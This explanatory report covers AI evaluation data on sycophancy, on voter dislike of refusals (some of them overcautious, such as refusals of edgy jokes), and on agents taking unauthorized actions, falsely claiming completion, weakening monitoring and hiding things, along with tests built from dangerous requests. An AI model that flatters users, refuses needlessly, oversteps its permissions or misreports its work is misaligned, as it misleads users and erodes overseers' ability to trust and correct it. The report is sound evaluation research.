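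The small models may still have copied a behavior that began with human ratings, because larger models already trained on human preferences wrote much of their fine-tuning data. The three models have at most 8 billion parameters each, and results could differ for the largest commercial models. Yang and colleagues also didn't train any model on Arena votes, which would directly test how training on those votes affects behavior.

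Developers can also introduce sycophancy without human votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using scores from an AI judge, with instructions that either emphasized or suppressed a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. Emphasizing the value led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% when the instructions suppressed it. They had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how common the effect is.

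### How much a particular model flatters

Arena's votes show a mild preference for agreement, which may extend to agreement with moral claims that deserve a challenge. They are much weaker evidence of how readily any one model flatters people. If both models in a battle flatter the user equally, the vote won't reflect it, and a model that flatters more than its rival may win because it also gives better answers.

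Researchers can measure a model's sycophancy by changing the user's stated opinion and keeping everything else the same. Naveed and Fain asked the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work, then repeated each request with the user's opinion added. When the user said they really liked the work, the feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the cases where it changed. When the user said they really disliked it, that figure was 2.2%. A battle includes only one version of the user's message, so reading both answers doesn't show whether either model would have answered differently if the user had expressed the opposite opinion.

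Models with high Arena scores can differ widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models the same 3,298 invented messages, each designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 0.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 48%, though both had been near the top of Arena's leaderboard. A Claude model wrote the messages, which may have affected the size of the gap, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

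How sycophantic a model is also depends on the information it has about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the person in the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across the 14 models, and by 21 points for GPT-4o mini. Many chatbots now keep such profiles, so the same model may flatter a regular user more than it flatters a stranger on Arena.

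## Refusals, agent records and the limits of votes as safety evidence

Voters mildly favour answers that agree with them but react far more strongly to refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured this reaction in the Arena release of 57,477 battles, a dataset where two votes decided first place.

### How refusals fare in battles

Pasch kept the 49,938 battles that had only one prompt each and sorted their 99,876 answers into five types. An ethical refusal turns down a request as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate. A technical refusal turns it down because the model lacks the ability or the information, such as today's gold price. Pasch labelled a refusal ethical if it gave both kinds of reason. Ethical and technical disclaimers mention the same kinds of concern but still attempt the task. All other answers count as normal.

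Pasch hand-labelled 3,500 answers from battles in which at least one answer contained a phrase like "I cannot", then trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
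| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Classifier errors can't explain why ethical refusals won only 8% of the time. If more than about 22% of the answers labelled as ethical refusals had been normal answers that won at the usual rate, those answers alone would have lifted the win rate above 8%. Weaker models don't fully explain the result either, because Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, after allowing for the models involved, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the prompt.

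Voters disliked short ethical refusals most. Each refusal's length was associated with its win rate, which was 9 points higher for one standard deviation of extra length, perhaps because longer refusals more often give a reason or suggest an alternative. Newer models often give a reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of refusals from the models it tested gave an ethical reason, while 23% gave no reason. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. But voters tend to dislike moralizing, so longer refusals that give ethical reasons may not win more votes.

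Refusals are common enough to affect a ranking. Under Arena's half-point rule, a normal answer in Pasch's data averages about 0.52 points and an ethical refusal about 0.29. A model that refuses 10% of its prompts on ethical grounds would lose about 2.3 percentage points from its average result, or roughly 16 points on Arena's scale. A developer could gain those points by making the model refuse less, whether or not the refusals were justified.

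### Whether refusing was right

Someone who asks how to get into a neighbour's email account will probably prefer the answer with instructions, and the neighbour has no vote. A vote against a refusal shows that the person asking was dissatisfied, which is likely whether the model was overcautious or right to refuse.

Pasch tried to separate these cases by running the prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech and requests for help with crime. It flagged only 30% of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals. Many of the others were about topics such as edgy jokes or cheating in video games, so voters probably had good reason to dislike many of those refusals. Refusals of flagged prompts did slightly better, winning 11% of votes and losing 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for unflagged prompts. But even on flagged prompts, voters chose the other answer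 about four times as often as the refusal.

Pasch's breakdown by type of content is less reliable. It gives identical results for 42 sexual prompts and 234 violent ones, and again for two groups of prompts about illegal activity, which looks like a copying error.

Asking people directly about ethics may not solve the problem. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated how ethically appropriate a chatbot's response was. The way the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in their ratings, with direct refusals rated worst. Whether the user's intent was benign accounted for less than 0.1%, although a safety judgment should depend heavily on what the user is trying to do.

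Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but that there was no such difference for technical refusals. Pasch calls this a "moderation bias". The term suggests that the human votes are the correct standard, but the judges may sometimes be right that a refusal was appropriate. To check, someone would have to assess the request itself.

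Refusals may also change what people ask. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to model both how users choose between answers and whether they make risky requests. If people stop making requests that models usually refuse, the votes will cover fewer of the cases that matter most for safety.

### A fault in one session in a thousand

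Rare faults barely affect a model's score, even when they are serious. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 sessions, the user always notices, and each time the model loses a vote it would otherwise have won. If it would have won 50% of its decisive votes without these faults, it now wins 49.9%, and its score falls by 0.7 points.

No leaderboard could detect the difference between a win rate of 50% and one of 49.9%. Distinguishing them with 95% confidence would take about 960,000 decisive votes between two models, and Claude Opus 4.6's rating still had a margin of error of 4 points after more than 72,000 votes. Yet a fault in one of every 1,000 sessions would occur 1,000 times a day in a product with a million daily sessions. A vote also counts the same whether the losing answer was a dull poem or an instruction that wiped a hard disk.

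The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that users notice every fault. Someone may vote for a program without seeing the security hole in it, or for medical advice that turns out to be wrong a month later. Some faults also help a model win. If an agent reports that all the tests passed when it never ran them, its answer looks better than an honest report of unfinished work. In such cases, more votes would only measure voters' preference for the faulty answer more precisely.

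Researchers have therefore also collected serious failures one by one. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organization that evaluates AI risks, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond what it was supposed to do and took steps to hide something. The catalogue shows that such failures happen but can't show how often, because nobody knows how many ordinary sessions took place alongside them.

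### Arena's Alignment Index

Records of whole sessions can reveal failures that a final answer hides. In October 2026 Arena launched its Alignment Index, which uses such records instead of preference votes. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across about 90,000 sessions in which people had used them as agents. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) names three signals, which IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes in more detail:

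- **Unauthorized action:** the agent does something the user didn't ask for. Deleting files without permission is one example.
- **False attribution:** the agent credits a statement or a fact to the wrong source.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent falsely claims to have finished a task.

These failures need different checks. If an agent says it ran a test, the session's list of commands should show whether it did. To catch a false attribution, someone has to compare the claim with the source. Unauthorized action is harder to judge because users rarely spell out everything they allow. A request to "clean up this folder" might permit the agent to delete old drafts, or only to sort them.

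Arena already had a method for scoring agent sessions without pairwise votes. As Arena (2026) describes it, the platform picks a model at random for each session and records several outcomes, such as whether the user marked the task as a success and whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist. For each outcome Y, a model's "net improvement" is its average result minus the average over all M models:

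$$\text{net improvement}(m) = E[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} E[Y \mid j]$$

If users confirm success in 62% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 50%, that model's net improvement is 12 points. Arena then averages the results for the different outcomes. Users get a model at random, so a model can't score well merely by attracting easier tasks.

However, user approval has the same weakness as a vote. Arena noticed that agents sometimes left part of a job undone but presented the job as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who misses this may click "approve", so bluffing can raise a model's performance score. The Alignment Index separately tracks false claims of completion, which should count against a model even when the user was satisfied.

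Combining different failures into one index can also hide differences that matter. Suppose one model takes unauthorized actions in 1% of sessions, makes false attributions in 5% and falsely claims completion in 3%. A second model has rates of 4%, 1% and 1%. If all three failures count equally, the second model has the better average, 2% against 3%, although it takes four times as many unauthorized actions. Someone choosing an agent to manage important files should prefer the first model, so the separate rates are more useful than the overall rank.

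### A different order from the votes

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest on the Alignment Index, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, and that Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

Voters had ranked the companies' models differently. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) reproduced the vote ranking of 8 April, in which two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were first and second, and OpenAI's highest model, GPT-5.4 High, was sixth. In early September, about a month before the index appeared, Claude Fable 5.1 was third in the votes. The rankings cover different models and dates, so the comparison is rough. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so the sixth model on the index may have failed only slightly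 more often than the first.

Performance on agent tasks gives a different order again. On the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published for 13 August, Claude Opus 5 led with a net improvement of 12.19%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 10.86%. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 first on 22 November, 107 points ahead of the next model. Fable 5.2 came out after the Alignment Index, so its lead doesn't contradict the ninth place of an earlier Fable. These rankings also come from agent sessions, so the difference between votes and session records can't be the only reason the orders differ. How well a model does a task is a different measurement from whether it stays within the user's instructions.

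### What 90,000 sessions can detect

If Arena's sessions were divided evenly, each of the 27 models would have about 3,300, enough to compare them on failures that occur in a few percent of sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In its public data, agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions, for instance by declaring unfinished work done, and seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9%. A model that failed in 1.8% of its 3,300 sessions would have about 60 failures, and one with twice that rate would have about 120.

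However, the same sample would contain only about three cases of a fault that occurs once in 1,000 sessions. A model with twice the rate would average six or seven, but about 18% of the time it would have no more cases than the safer model. The Alignment Index can detect much that votes don't, but a sample of this size is too small to rank models by their rarest failures.

Labelling errors also matter more when failures are uncommon. Suppose that 2% of a model's sessions contain a real failure, and that the labelling method catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the good sessions. It will flag about 3.8% of sessions, and just over half of the flags will be wrong. If another model has a true failure rate of 1%, the same method will flag about 2.9% of its sessions. The first model fails twice as often as the second, but its sessions are flagged less than a third more often.

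The errors could also favour particular models. An agent that describes its work in detail makes more claims that someone could mark as false than a terse agent does. If language models do the labelling, they may also be lenient towards models from their own family. In a separate study of answers, Arena found that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did.

### The same label for mistakes and lies

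A session record shows what an agent did and wrote, but not necessarily why. An agent that falsely reports success may have misread an error message, or it may have understood the message and deceived the user by hiding the failure. The think tank CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, warns against confusing ordinary errors with cases in which a model conceals information to achieve a goal. The term "deceptive completion" suggests concealment, but a false claim of success can come from either. Both misinform the user, so it makes sense to count both, but the total doesn't measure how often models intend to deceive.

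An important advantage of real sessions over prepared tests is that a model is less likely to behave well only because it has noticed a test. People using an agent for their own work bring tasks that no test designer chose, and the consequences are real. When Arena announced the index, it argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once models recognize that they are being tested.

A drawback of this realism is that models face different tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* warns that its own comparisons between models are unreliable, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. Random assignment, as in Arena's performance ranking, would solve most of this problem, but sessions would still differ because users respond to what the agent does. A capable agent that is trusted with a second and third task has more chances to do something unauthorized than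 an agent whose user gives up after ten minutes. Comparing failures per task or per action would therefore be fairer than comparing failures per session.

Arena says the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, but the laboratories it ranks are also its customers. Outsiders could judge its neutrality more easily if they could check the labels. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which means publishing audit results, checks for leaked test questions and a second score on any cleaner subset of the data. Ganhotra was writing about coding benchmarks, but Arena could follow the same principle by publishing a sample of labelled sessions, with private details removed, and an estimate of how often the labels are wrong.

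### Giving every model the same dangerous requests

In December 2026 Arena published a safety ranking that compares models on the same tasks. According to IT之家, Arena took 735 dangerous requests, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, which worked in an isolated environment without internet access. Other models then judged whether each run had helped with the request.

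| Model | Runs that helped | Requests helped with at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 3.6% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.4% | – |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| Average of all 15 | about 15% | 28.8% |

Repeating a request often gets a model to help, though less often than the results of single runs would suggest. If the MiniMax model had an independent 44.2% chance of helping on each run, it would help at least once in five runs for about 95% of the requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, so the model consistently refused some requests and was much more willing to help with others.

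The final message could also be misleading. In 29.5% of cases, the model took some action before refusing. The action might have been harmless, such as opening a folder, but someone who read only the last message would have seen a plain refusal. Models that began by using a tool went on to help in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. A model that is about to refuse has little reason to start with a tool, so this difference doesn't show that making a model write first would make it safer.

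These runs had no human user to argue with the model or rephrase the request, and Arena hasn't yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini this way. The ranking also measures only whether models help with dangerous requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also tests whether models answer harmless requests. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when a request uses common tricks to get around refusals.
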